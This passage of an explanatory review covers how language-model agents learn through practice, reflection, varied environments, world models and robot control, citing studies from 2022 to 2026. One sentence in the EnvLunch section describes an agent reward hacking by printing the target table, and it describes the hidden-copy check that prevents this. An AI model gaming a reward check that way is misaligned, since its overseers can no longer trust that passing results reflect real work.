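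Carta and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in ScienceWorld, a text game set in a laboratory. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that language models trained by imitation did worse there than a much smaller network that started from random parameters and learned by trial and error. But when Carta and colleagues ran the same kind of small network in BabyAI-Text, using Wang and colleagues' code, it was one of the agents that stayed below 20%. The ScienceWorld result alone therefore doesn't establish that practice matters more than reading.

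Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, used trial and error to train Llama-3.1-8B, a language model ten times the size of GLAM's, in the game ScienceWorld. Its success rate stayed near zero even after extensive training, so they had to train it on expert demonstrations first. An agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Imitating experts can get it to succeed sometimes, and trial and error can then improve it further.

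### When every attempt fails

Most of the 2026 work has replaced PPO's estimate of expected reward with a comparison between attempts. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts the same task several times, usually eight. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successes get an advantage of about 1.73 and the failures get about −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, even if it didn't help. The model also writes out its reasoning and then an action, whereas GLAM chose from a list of scored commands.

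If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Structured Environment Scaling for Large Language Model Agentic Reasoning*, work out how often this happens. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and there are G attempts, the chance that a task teaches the model anything is

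1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight attempts, this probability is over 99% when p is one half and about 8% when p is one in a hundred. Yu and colleagues trained models to answer questions by searching Freebase, a database of about 950 million facts, with at most 16 searches per question. They estimate that 64% of their questions would have produced no update.

Their remedy is to choose the questions more carefully. On six tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.4% after training on questions in random order, 64.9% with the hardest kinds first, and 70.7% with the easiest first. The best result, 71.4%, came from continually shifting the training towards the kinds of question the model was getting right about half the time. Demonstrations helped for the same reason. The model scored 30.1% at the start, 49.7% after imitation alone, 59.4% after trial and error alone, and the 66.4% reported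 above after imitation followed by trial and error.

All this practice takes a lot of computation. GLAM had to run the network once for every possible command at every step, and Carta and colleagues say this limited them to one environment and rather small models. Group methods avoid scoring every command but repeat each task. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) let their agents take up to 30 turns per attempt in a simulated household and made eight attempts at each task, so a single task could require 240 turns before the model learned anything from it.

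### Learning from reflection

A reward of zero shows that an attempt failed but not why. The observations often contain the reason. For example, if the agent walked into a hole, the game reported it, and a language model can use that report to infer why the attempt failed.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, build reflection into training. The model attempts a task and gets feedback. If it did badly, it writes a reflection on what to change and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. The reflection is given the same reward as the second attempt, so training favours advice that works. Finally, the model learns to reproduce its successful second attempts from the task description alone, so after training it no longer needs to reflect or try twice.

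They tested this on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, on Sokoban, where it pushes boxes to their targets, and on HotpotQA, where it answers questions with a search tool. In the two grid games they told the model which actions it had but not the rules or what the symbols stood for. To keep the computing equal, ordinary reinforcement learning got ten attempts per task, and the new method got five first and five second attempts. Another version allowed a second attempt and showed the model its first one, but replaced the reflection with a general instruction to do better. The average rewards at the end were:

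| Model and task | Ordinary | Second attempt, no reflection | Second attempt with reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Reflection helped in all six rows. The rise from 0.06 to 0.87 in Sokoban came mostly from the rest of the procedure, since a second attempt without reflection already gave 0.59. The method also stores useful reflections for later tasks, but this made little difference in most cases, and Olmo scored slightly higher in Sokoban without it (0.24). Shi and colleagues think a weak model may store mistaken advice early on and then keep following it.

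A model that learns from experience which symbol is a wall has gained functional grounding in that game. Shi and colleagues tested the models in the games used for training, so the results don't show whether the models would also learn from their mistakes in a different game.

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) use two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an actor and a reflector. The actor attempts tasks and is not trained. The reflector reads the actor's last three or five attempts and rewrites the actor's instructions, and the actor then gets new tasks of the same type. To train the reflector, they have the actor repeat the old tasks with the new instructions and use its success as the reward. The instructions are in plain English, so anyone can inspect what the reflector adds.

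Shalev and colleagues trained reflectors on four types of household task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house, and tested them on two others. On one of these, cooling an object and putting it somewhere, the actor succeeded 13% of the time with its original instructions. An untrained reflector raised that to 42% and a trained one to 49%, when each saw three attempts at a time. Most of the improvement therefore came from an ability the model had before this training. In one case the trained reflector identified that the actor lacked a method for cooling things and instructed it to look for the fridge. Any language model's training data includes text about fridges, so the instruction mainly prompted the actor to use information it already had.

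They also took reflectors trained on MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, and used them in ALFWorld. The one that read five attempts beat an untrained reflector on four of the six household tasks, and raised the success rate for heating an object from 22% to 41%. The one that read three attempts did worse than an untrained reflector on all six. The scores are somewhat inflated, because each is for the best of ten sets of instructions, chosen on the same tasks used for scoring. This applies to trained and untrained reflectors alike, so it affects the comparison less than the absolute numbers.

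Training can also build written lessons into the model's parameters. In *Self-Improving Large Language Models via Progressive Experience Evolution*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics problems before ordinary reinforcement learning and improved results by an average of 1.16 percentage points over reinforcement learning alone.

### More environments

If an agent learns habits that suit only the environment it trains in, a natural response is to train it in more environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things: collecting more attempts in one environment, adding tasks that follow the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. Adding errands in the same kitchen is scaling in the second sense, but it wouldn't prepare an agent for a place where doors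 open differently.

Making a new environment takes a lot of work, because someone has to build it, write the tasks and provide a way to check the results. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen recent projects that produce environments on a large scale, by hand, with language models or from material on the web. Its own method generates the tasks automatically. A program picks a random series of valid operations on a database, runs them, and shows the agent only the resulting table. The agent then has to explore the database and find a query that gives the same result. The questions needn't make sense. One example pairs every postseason baseball batting record with every fielding record of the same player and counts the pairs by number of fielding errors.

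An agent could cheat by printing the table it was shown, which is a simple case of reward hacking. To prevent this, the program also runs the agent's query on hidden, altered copies of the database and gives a reward only if the results agree there too.

Liu, Gao and colleagues warmed up two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on 1,600 of these tasks, drawn from 112 databases and 398 separate tables. The warm-up took three to four hours. They then trained the models as usual on six data-analysis benchmarks, with varying numbers of human-labelled examples, and compared them with models that had skipped the warm-up. The warmed-up models were over 9 points more accurate on average. When the other models matched the accuracy that the warmed-up models reached with the fewest labelled examples, they needed 8 to 32 times as many examples.

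Perhaps any extra training on databases would have helped. To check, they tried other warm-ups on the same material:

| Warm-up | Change in accuracy, 4B model | Change in accuracy, 9B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovering random queries by trial and error | +9.6 | +9.3 |
| Reading text that describes the tables | −3.5 | −2.4 |
| Imitating successful attempts at the same random queries | −5.7 | −4.7 |
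| Trial and error on questions the model wrote itself (three versions) | +5.2 to +6.4 | −4.0 to +1.6 |

In these controls, neither reading about the databases nor copying successful attempts helped, so the benefit came from practice. The last row suggests that practice also needs a reliable reward, since the model wrote its own questions and answers and nothing checked that the answers were right.

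Liu, Gao and colleagues also tried to measure what the models had learned. They made a sales table in which three columns could each use any of four coding schemes, giving 64 possible tables. Each query rules some of them out. The uncertainty is the base-2 logarithm of the number remaining, so it starts at 6 bits and reaches 0 when only one table is left. The warmed-up models reduced this uncertainty more than models given no warm-up or a different kind. They had apparently become better at gathering the information they needed, which improves their reasoning about what to do next but not necessarily their understanding of any word.

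The warm-up also improved scores on seven benchmarks outside data analysis, by an average of 5.5 points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller. The gain was 14 to 15 points in answering questions from Wikipedia passages and 2 to 4 in ALFWorld, but the smaller model gained nothing in editing spreadsheets. Models with and without the warm-up all trained on each benchmark before the test, so the results show that the warm-up made later learning easier, but not that its skills carried over without further training.

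### What carries over to other environments

Xi and colleagues tested that stronger claim. They trained models in one environment and then tried them in four others without further training. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, which is about making items as in the game Minecraft; ALFWorld; and BabyAI, the game on which BabyAI-Text is based. For Qwen2.5-7B, the changes in percentage points were:

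| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Largest change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | BabyAI, +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | WebShop, −18.3 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere. The two largest changes elsewhere were both in WebShop, where an untrained agent tends to paste the whole instruction into the search box. Training in SearchQA helped because it taught the agent to search for the important details and pick them out of a long page. Training in BabyAI reduced success in WebShop from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues found that agents trained in BabyAI came to depend on the list of available actions it shows at every step, which WebShop doesn't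 provide. GLAM's prompt also contained such a list.

Gains transfer well between tasks in the same environment. Training on the easier half of WebShop's tasks raised success on the harder half from 17% to 78%. Xi and colleagues also found that agents could train in one environment after another without forgetting much. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 86.3% in WebShop, compared with 86.5% before the TextCraft training. So developers can add environments, even if training in one does little for the others.

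Liu, Guan and colleagues got worse results with Llama-3.1-8B. Starting from the version they had prepared with demonstrations, they trained it in one of four environments (ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban or ScienceWorld) and tested it in the other three. Success fell in all twelve comparisons. Training in ALFWorld raised success there by 60.6 points but cut it in ScienceWorld from 18% to 10%, although both games involve moving through rooms and handling objects. Training in Sokoban, a grid puzzle, reduced success in ScienceWorld less, to 13%.

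They suggest that agents keep more of their general ability if the training environment gives them a lot of information to sort through and requires long plans. This conclusion is tentative because they compared only four environments. They did test the effect of more information by adding irrelevant remarks to the observations, such as that the wall is painted blue. Agents trained this way did better in the other environments overall, by between 6% and 43% of their earlier success rates, but in 14 of 15 comparisons they were still worse than before any of this training. Having the model reason step by step during training also protected its performance in other environments, though it didn't always help in the training environment.

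Another approach is to train the model to predict the effects of its actions. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), this raised a small model's success rate on WebShop from 5.7% to 10.8%, although the model was trained only in ALFWorld.

The best evidence of transfer comes from Yu and colleagues' Freebase experiments, and the design of their environment may be part of the reason. Earlier researchers had cut a small piece out of the database for each question, with the answer inside it. Yu and colleagues examined one widely used collection of these pieces and ranked the entries in each by number of links, ignoring the question. A correct answer was in the top ten 33% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random choice. An agent could learn to exploit that pattern, which would be useless elsewhere. Yu and colleagues' environment is the full database, where the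 agent has to decide which links to follow and when to stop.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B could also search Wikipedia passages, a task it had never practised. It averaged 42.9% on seven question sets, up from 18.8%. Two models trained directly on passage search reached 40.6% and 38.2%. Searching was the skill that carried over, as it was with SearchQA and WebShop.

Yu and colleagues also report gains in mathematics and logic without any tools, which would be evidence of better general reasoning. The same model's score on six tests rose from 28.9% to 51.8%. Part of this gain probably came from a change in how it presented its answers, because its score on grade-school word problems rose from 30.2%, which is low for such a model, to 88.2%. SIE is a more informative comparison. It also uses reinforcement learning on structured data but puts the relevant facts in the prompt, so the model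 never has to search, and it reached 47.5%. Searching therefore accounts for roughly 4 of the 23 points, and even those may come partly from the stronger model's demonstrations that Yu and colleagues started with.

Learning to search beat SIE by 8 points for Qwen2.5-14B and by 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The differences were greatest on hard logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Qwen solved 65% of these puzzles after learning to search and 45.5% after SIE, while Llama solved about 15% with either method.

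## Predicting what an action will do

An agent that can predict the results of its actions can compare plans without trying them. A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next, given the current situation and an action. Researchers use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it also covers video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

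Agents in text games learn to predict what an action will do from the results of their own actions. A model trained on text has only records of what other people did, and even accurate records can mislead it about what an action will do.

### Heaters and cold rooms

Suppose that half of all days are cold. The heater is on in 90% of homes on cold days and in 10% on warm days. On a cold day, a room stays cold with probability 0.4 if the heater is on and with probability 1 if it is off. On warm days no room is cold. The chance of a cold room is then:

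| | Heater on | Heater off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the records | 36% | 10% |
| If everyone had to do the same | 20% | 50% |

In the records, 90% of the homes with the heater on are having a cold day, and 40% of those homes stay cold, so 36% of all homes with the heater on are cold (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36). Only 10% of the homes with the heater off are having a cold day, but all of those are cold, so the figure is 10%. Anyone who relied on the records alone would conclude that heaters make rooms cold. Half of all days are cold, so if everyone switched the heater on whatever the weather, 20% of rooms would be cold (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If everyone switched it off, 50% would be cold.

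The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do(on)" for switching the heater on regardless of the circumstances. With w for the weather, the two calculations are:

P(cold room | on) = Σ_w P(w | on) · P(cold room | on, w)

P(cold room | do(on)) = Σ_w P(w) · P(cold room | on, w)

They differ only in how much weight each kind of weather gets. If the records include the weather, a careful reader can calculate the heater's effect without using one. But the reader has to know to correct for the weather, and many records leave such things out.

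Pearl concluded that a system which only fits observed data can learn which things tend to occur together, but not what would happen if someone intervened. If that is right, this limit applies to any language model that has only learned to predict text.

### Learning to experiment by reading

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that text contains more than observations, since people write up experiments and programmers describe which change fixed a bug. The result of an experiment is still causal evidence when someone reads about it instead of running the experiment. A reader can also learn how to experiment and apply the method to something nobody has written about.

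They tested this with five variables, A to E, linked by a different network of causes in each episode. The agent could first intervene five times, each time setting one variable to 4 or −4 and observing the others. It then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. It learned only by copying recordings of an expert, who tested every variable in turn and then chose the best action. D never influenced E in the recordings, even indirectly, but in the tests the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent discovered this from its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had given the highest value before.

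The agent needs to be able to intervene at test time. When Lampinen and colleagues let it only watch the variables change by themselves, it did much worse, though still better than with no information. It also needed varied examples. The original recordings covered 1,277 network structures, and the agent generalised less well with 428 and poorly with 195.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In their game, the player earns a reward by choosing an object that is unique in colour, shape or texture, and must alter objects to find out which of the three properties matters. Chinchilla first read four example games, in which only two of the properties ever mattered. It could then solve games where the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The conditions were favourable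 because the model chose from a short list of options, and Lampinen and colleagues had picked the best of ten sets of examples, based on games where one of the two familiar properties mattered.

The reply answers the strong form of Pearl's objection, but it doesn't make interaction unnecessary. A model may have learned from text to test a heater by switching it on and off on randomly chosen days. To find out whether the heater in a particular house works, it still has to run that test or ask someone who has. Lampinen and colleagues themselves expect training with active practice to give more robust strategies than training on text alone.

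### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned to predict its environment, no matter how it was trained.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that don't change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, though it may take many steps. It sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as opening the dishwasher and then putting a mug on the table, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

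Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out an estimate P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a dishwasher door opens with probability 0.7 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, the estimate of that probability could be off by as much as 0.22. With 101 sub-goals, it could be off by at most 0.07. The bound is weak for rare events. Even with 101 sub-goals, the estimate for an event with probability 0.01 could be off by about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself.

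The proof has the agent choose between two bets. The agent must pull the door ten times. If its first move is to the left, it succeeds only if the door opens at most r times, and if its first move is to the right, it succeeds only if the door opens more than r times. When r is 6, going left would succeed only 35% of the time, so a good agent goes right. When r is 7, going left would succeed 62% of the time, so it goes left. The switch at 7 out of 10 shows that the door opens about 70% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error depends on δ.

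The method doesn't work for an agent that only has to get its next step right. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities, since it only has to pick the action most likely to work. They tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good on average and improved as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

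Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, provided that δ is below one half. The extension also covers agents that see only part of the state, or even none of it. Cifuentes explains that the goals concern the real state of the environment, so an agent can reach one without knowing that it has. The result need not hold if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and it might also fail if the agent has to be quick.

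The theorem is about the probabilities of events, and its goals are logical formulas, so an agent could predict perfectly what the dishwasher door will do without connecting its predictions to the word "door". The result supports a link between competence and the predictive part of functional grounding, but it is not evidence about reference. It also doesn't favour interaction over reading, because the proof makes no assumption about where the agent's knowledge came from. Richens and colleagues stress that although the agent's policy contains the predictive information, the agent may not use it to plan.

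A language model would also have to be good enough for the theorem to apply. GLAM's agent was far from good enough, since it usually failed when it had to pick up one object and then another.

### Three ways to supply the predictions

The simplest way to give a language model better predictions is to let it consult a simulator. *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) does this for questions about elementary physics. It gives the example of an early model that was asked which of two baseballs dropped from the same height lands first. The model answered that the heavier one does, because it has "more mass and therefore more gravity". In the *Mind's Eye* system, a second language model turns the question into code. MuJoCo, a physics engine, runs the code, and a program adds the outcome to the prompt in words. According to the newsletter Import AI (2022), the code-writing model had trained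 on 200,000 pairs of texts and programs in the style of the test questions.

*Mind's Eye* reports that on a test with 39 kinds of question, GPT-3 without the simulator answered 24% correctly with no examples and 38.2% with a few. Across the models tested, the simulator added an average of 27.9 percentage points without examples and 46.0 with them. These gains are large, but MuJoCo does all the physics. The language model learns nothing from the exchange, so without the simulator it will make the same mistake about baseballs.

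*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) notes that language models reason better about a simulator's output when it describes events, such as two balls colliding, than when it is a long list of positions and speeds. The paper's method learns programs that pick out such events from these lists.

Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Meet World Models*, updated a language model's parameters using experience from VirtualHome, a simulated household. They collected this experience in two ways. In the first, a search program looked for a series of actions that would complete a chore, earning 2 points for each part of the goal and losing 0.1 for each step. In the second, simulated people wandered around moving objects at random while a program recorded where everything went. Xiang and colleagues turned the records into four kinds of exercise: planning a chore,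 naming a chore from its steps, counting the objects in a place, and listing the rooms an object had passed through.

The training penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for predicting ordinary text, to keep the model from forgetting its other abilities. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, improved from 30% to 67% at counting and from 34 to 99 out of 100 at tracking objects, where ChatGPT scored 60. Its plans for chores became more like human-written plans, scoring 51 instead of 34. Its ability to predict ordinary text got only slightly worse.

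The language model never acted in VirtualHome. It read accounts of what others had done there, so it was a passive learner, like the agent that copied an expert. A short program could also have generated stories about Tom carrying an apple from room to room without simulating a house. Xiang and colleagues did not compare the simulator with such a program, so it is unclear how much the simulator contributed. The skills were also fairly separate. A smaller model trained without the object tracking exercises scored 30 on tracking, about the same as before any training, compared with 86 when trained on the full set.

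In *Thinking by Doing*, Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by having it solve Sokoban puzzles and mazes and play a game in which a taxi collects and delivers passengers. During training, one copy had to write its whole plan before making a move, while another could make a few moves, see the result and think again. In the tests, every model had to give its whole plan at once, with no feedback. Interactive training could therefore improve a model's score only if the model had learned to predict what the feedback would have been.

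Shu and colleagues also made two changes to stop the model from relying on feedback too much. They multiplied the reward by the share of moves that changed anything, so a solution in which 5 of 20 moves ran into a wall earned 0.75 instead of 1. They also lowered the limit on turns as training went on, to halfway between the average and the highest number in recent attempts. These are the success rates in percent:

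| Test | Before training | Trained on whole plans | Trained interactively | With both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 3 | 49 | 64 | 79 |
| Sokoban, larger map | 1 | 2 | 41 or 47 | 53 |
| Sokoban, more boxes | 1 | 0 | 41 or 47 | 50 |
| Maze | 2 | 75 | 84 | 88 |
| Maze, larger map | 0 | 27 | 37 | 51 |
| Taxi | 6 | 39 | 39 | 62 |

(Shu and colleagues give the two figures for harder Sokoban in one order in one place and in the opposite order in another.)

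The most striking results are in the second and third rows. The model that trained on whole plans solved half the ordinary Sokoban puzzles but almost none of the harder ones, so it had probably learned tricks that suited puzzles of one size. The models that trained through interaction seem to have learned more about how boxes move. These results are good evidence that interaction can improve functional grounding within a game.

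OpenAI's o3, a larger reasoning model, did well without this particular training, solving 99% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles and 90% of those on larger maps. Interaction doesn't work for every model. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, did not get better at solving puzzles in one go as it practised with feedback. Shu and colleagues think it lacked the habit of checking and correcting its own reasoning.

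They also report gains outside the games. After Sokoban training with both changes, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 63.4% to 68.5%, and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 59.9% to 62.2%. They give no such scores for the model that trained on whole plans, so these gains don't show that the two changes improved general reasoning. Any extra practice at long reasoning might have had the same effect.

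### Language models as simulators

A language model can also simulate the environment. It reads a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, then writes what the agent would observe. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that an action can change the environment without producing any visible result, which makes simulation harder. For example, the computer may display nothing after an agent deletes a file, but the simulator has to account for the deletion when the agent looks for the file ten steps later.

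Some models do this without special training, but not reliably. *WorldLLM* (2025) tested one in a text game about picking things up and making plants and animals grow. The test counted how often the true next observation was among the model's three most probable predictions. The model then got a set of theories about the game, written in plain language and based on what an exploring agent had found:

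| What happens next | Without theories | With theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent stands next to something | 82% | 100% |
| It holds one object | 100% | 71% |
| It holds two objects | 0% | 34% |
| A plant grows | 0% | 40% |
| A small animal grows | 0% | 2% |
| A big animal grows | 0% | 8% |

The theories helped the model predict most of the events it had missed entirely, but they made it worse at predicting an easy one, and the results varied a lot between runs. Reading about plants and animals was evidently not enough for the model to predict how this game would describe them growing.

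Developers now train models specifically to predict the effects of actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that learns to predict the next observation in seven domains, including web search, Android phones, web pages and computer terminals. Such a simulator could let an agent practise without damaging real systems.

Small errors add up when an agent practises for long. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the accuracy of language-model simulators falls substantially as the simulated sequence gets longer. If each prediction is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a sequence of 20 predictions is entirely right only 36% of the time. One response is to predict only a few steps ahead. WebDreamer, which the survey describes, uses a language model to predict the results of several possible clicks on a web page before the agent clicks. Imagine-then-Plan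 decides each time how far ahead to look, according to *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses single-step predictions during training. The agent proposes several actions and carries out one. A world model predicts what the agent would have observed after each different proposal, and the agent's chance of success is estimated from each prediction. Comparing an action with its alternatives could show which steps helped, which GRPO does not show because it gives every step in an attempt the same credit.

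The heater problem can return here if the simulator learned from recordings of people, who may have acted on information the recordings leave out. People switch on heaters when the weather is cold, so a simulator that isn't given the weather could learn that switching on a heater leads to a cold room. This error doesn't arise if the recordings come from an agent that saw only what the simulator is also given, because nothing hidden from the simulator influenced the agent's choices.

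### Generated worlds

Genie, a series of models from Google DeepMind, generates worlds in pictures instead of words. The user or an agent presses a key, and the model draws what comes next. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) reports that the second version could turn one image into a playable scene and correctly redraw parts that had been out of view. Scenes lasted up to a minute, though most of DeepMind's examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds.

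Genie 3 followed in August 2025. BGR's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3* gave its time limit as several minutes, but later reports imply about one minute. Genie 4 came out as a research preview on October 27, 2026. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes and adds sound, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Users can change the weather or add a person by typing a request while the scene is running. The characters can also talk.

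DeepMind wants to use these worlds to train agents, because building varied environments by hand is slow. One such agent is SIMA 2, presented in November 2025, which uses a Gemini model to play three-dimensional games. It looks at the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. DeepMind also tried it in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 can practise without human demonstrations, because a Gemini model sets it tasks and estimates how well it did. Because that reward is a model's estimate, it is less firmly grounded than the score in a text game, where the program tracks whether the mug is on the table. DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 had trouble with very long tasks and had only a short memory of past events.

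The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports an experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon broke a robot's task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that the robot could in effect rehearse the task. Two minutes of simulation is enough for a short task such as fetching a mug, but not for a longer one such as cooking dinner. The article also reports that details can still drift in longer scenes and that written text is often wrong.

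A model that generates a simulated world may also have learned from video which events tend to happen together. In most footage of people opening umbrellas, it is raining. A model that had learned only this might make it rain whenever an agent opened an umbrella, and the agent would wrongly learn that opening umbrellas causes rain. Finding this mistake would require testing whether simulated actions have the right effects, because more realistic pictures wouldn't reveal it.

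### Is text too thin?

Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li argue that language models can't learn enough about the world from text. In 2024, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly 20 million bytes per second through the optic nerves, has taken in about 10^15 bytes. That is about fifty times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text that the largest language models had trained on. He wants AI to learn mainly from video and other sensory data, by predicting the important features of what comes next and ignoring details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

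In a 2025 essay, Li called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and argued for models that can generate worlds with consistent geometry and physics and respond to actions taken in them. AMD has since bought Li's company, World Labs, for $8.2 billion, according to The Indian Express.

The number of bytes in data is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from it. At LeCun's rate, staring at a closed cupboard for ten minutes delivers 12 billion bytes, about as many as 12,000 long books contain. People write down what they found worth noticing, so text leaves out most of the repetition. People blind from birth never receive this visual data, yet they understand how kitchens work. But they do have touch, movement and hearing, so their case is stronger evidence against the importance of sight than against the importance of having a body.

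Text also contains much more than its critics expected, including information about how colours and directions are laid out and reports of people's experiments. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives some support to LeCun's view that a capable agent needs a world model, but it also implies that a sufficiently capable language model would already have one, even if nobody set out to build it.

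The evidence on physical prediction is more favourable to LeCun and Li. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* concludes from a range of tests that models which reason well in words are often poor at predicting and controlling physical events, and rarely perform nearly as well as people. LeCun and Li's case is strongest for things that people rarely put into words. For example, people often write that a wet mug is slippery, but hardly ever how much more tightly to grip it.

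## Connecting words to robot bodies

To fetch a mug, a robot has to turn the word "mug" into arm and hand movements, and grip more tightly if the mug is wet. In 2022, engineers at Google used a language model only to choose among skills a robot already had. A year later, they trained a language model to output the movements directly.

### Choosing a skill that can succeed

A language model asked how a robot would bring an apple may answer that the robot could go to a shop and buy one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives this example of a reasonable answer that doesn't help a robot with a fixed set of abilities. The paper's system, SayCan, makes the language model choose from a list of those abilities, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge".

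At each step, the language model estimates how likely each description is to be the right next step, much as GLAM scored its commands. A second network looks at the camera image and estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at that skill from where it is. SayCan multiplies the two:

score = p(description | instruction and steps so far) × p(success | camera image, description)

Suppose someone asks for a can of cola and no can is within reach. The language model might give "pick up the can" a probability of 0.6, but the second network estimates that the robot would succeed only one time in ten, so the score is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. "Go to the table" gets 0.3 from the language model and 0.9 from the second network, for a score of 0.27, so the robot goes to the table. The program adds that step to the prompt and scores every action again. The can is now in view, so picking it up has a good chance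 of success. The robot continues until "done" gets the highest score.

The second network learned its estimates by trial and error in a simulator, with a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing. With these rewards and no discounting, the expected reward is the probability of success.

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, using Google's PaLM as the language model. SayCan chose a correct series of skills for 84% of the instructions and carried out the whole series for 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the second network, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The difference was largest for instructions that depended on the situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% without the second network.

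The language model caused about two thirds of the remaining errors. It often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects, and it had trouble with requests like "a snack that isn't an apple". The robot performed better with a stronger language model. With FLAN, a weaker one, only 70% of the plans were correct.

SayCan doesn't train its language model, PaLM, or give it images of the kitchen. The functional grounding belongs to the whole system, and the meaning of "can" in PaLM doesn't change.

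### Movements as tokens

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models trained on text and images from the web and trained them to output robot movements the same way they output words, without the list of skills. A model that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements is called a vision-language-action model.

At each step RT-2 outputs eight numbers. One says whether the task is finished, three say how far to move the hand along each axis, three say how far to rotate it, and one sets the gripper. Each range of movement is divided into 256 equal bins, and each bin has its own token. If the hand can move between −0.1 and 0.1 metres along an axis in one step, each bin is about 0.8 millimetres wide. A move of 0.03 metres falls at

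(0.03 + 0.1) / 0.2 × 256 = 166.4,

which is bin 166, counting from 0. The model outputs the token for 166, and a program converts it back into a movement of about 3 centimetres. One version of RT-2 used the tokens for ordinary whole numbers. For the other, Brohan and colleagues took over the 256 tokens that the model used least.

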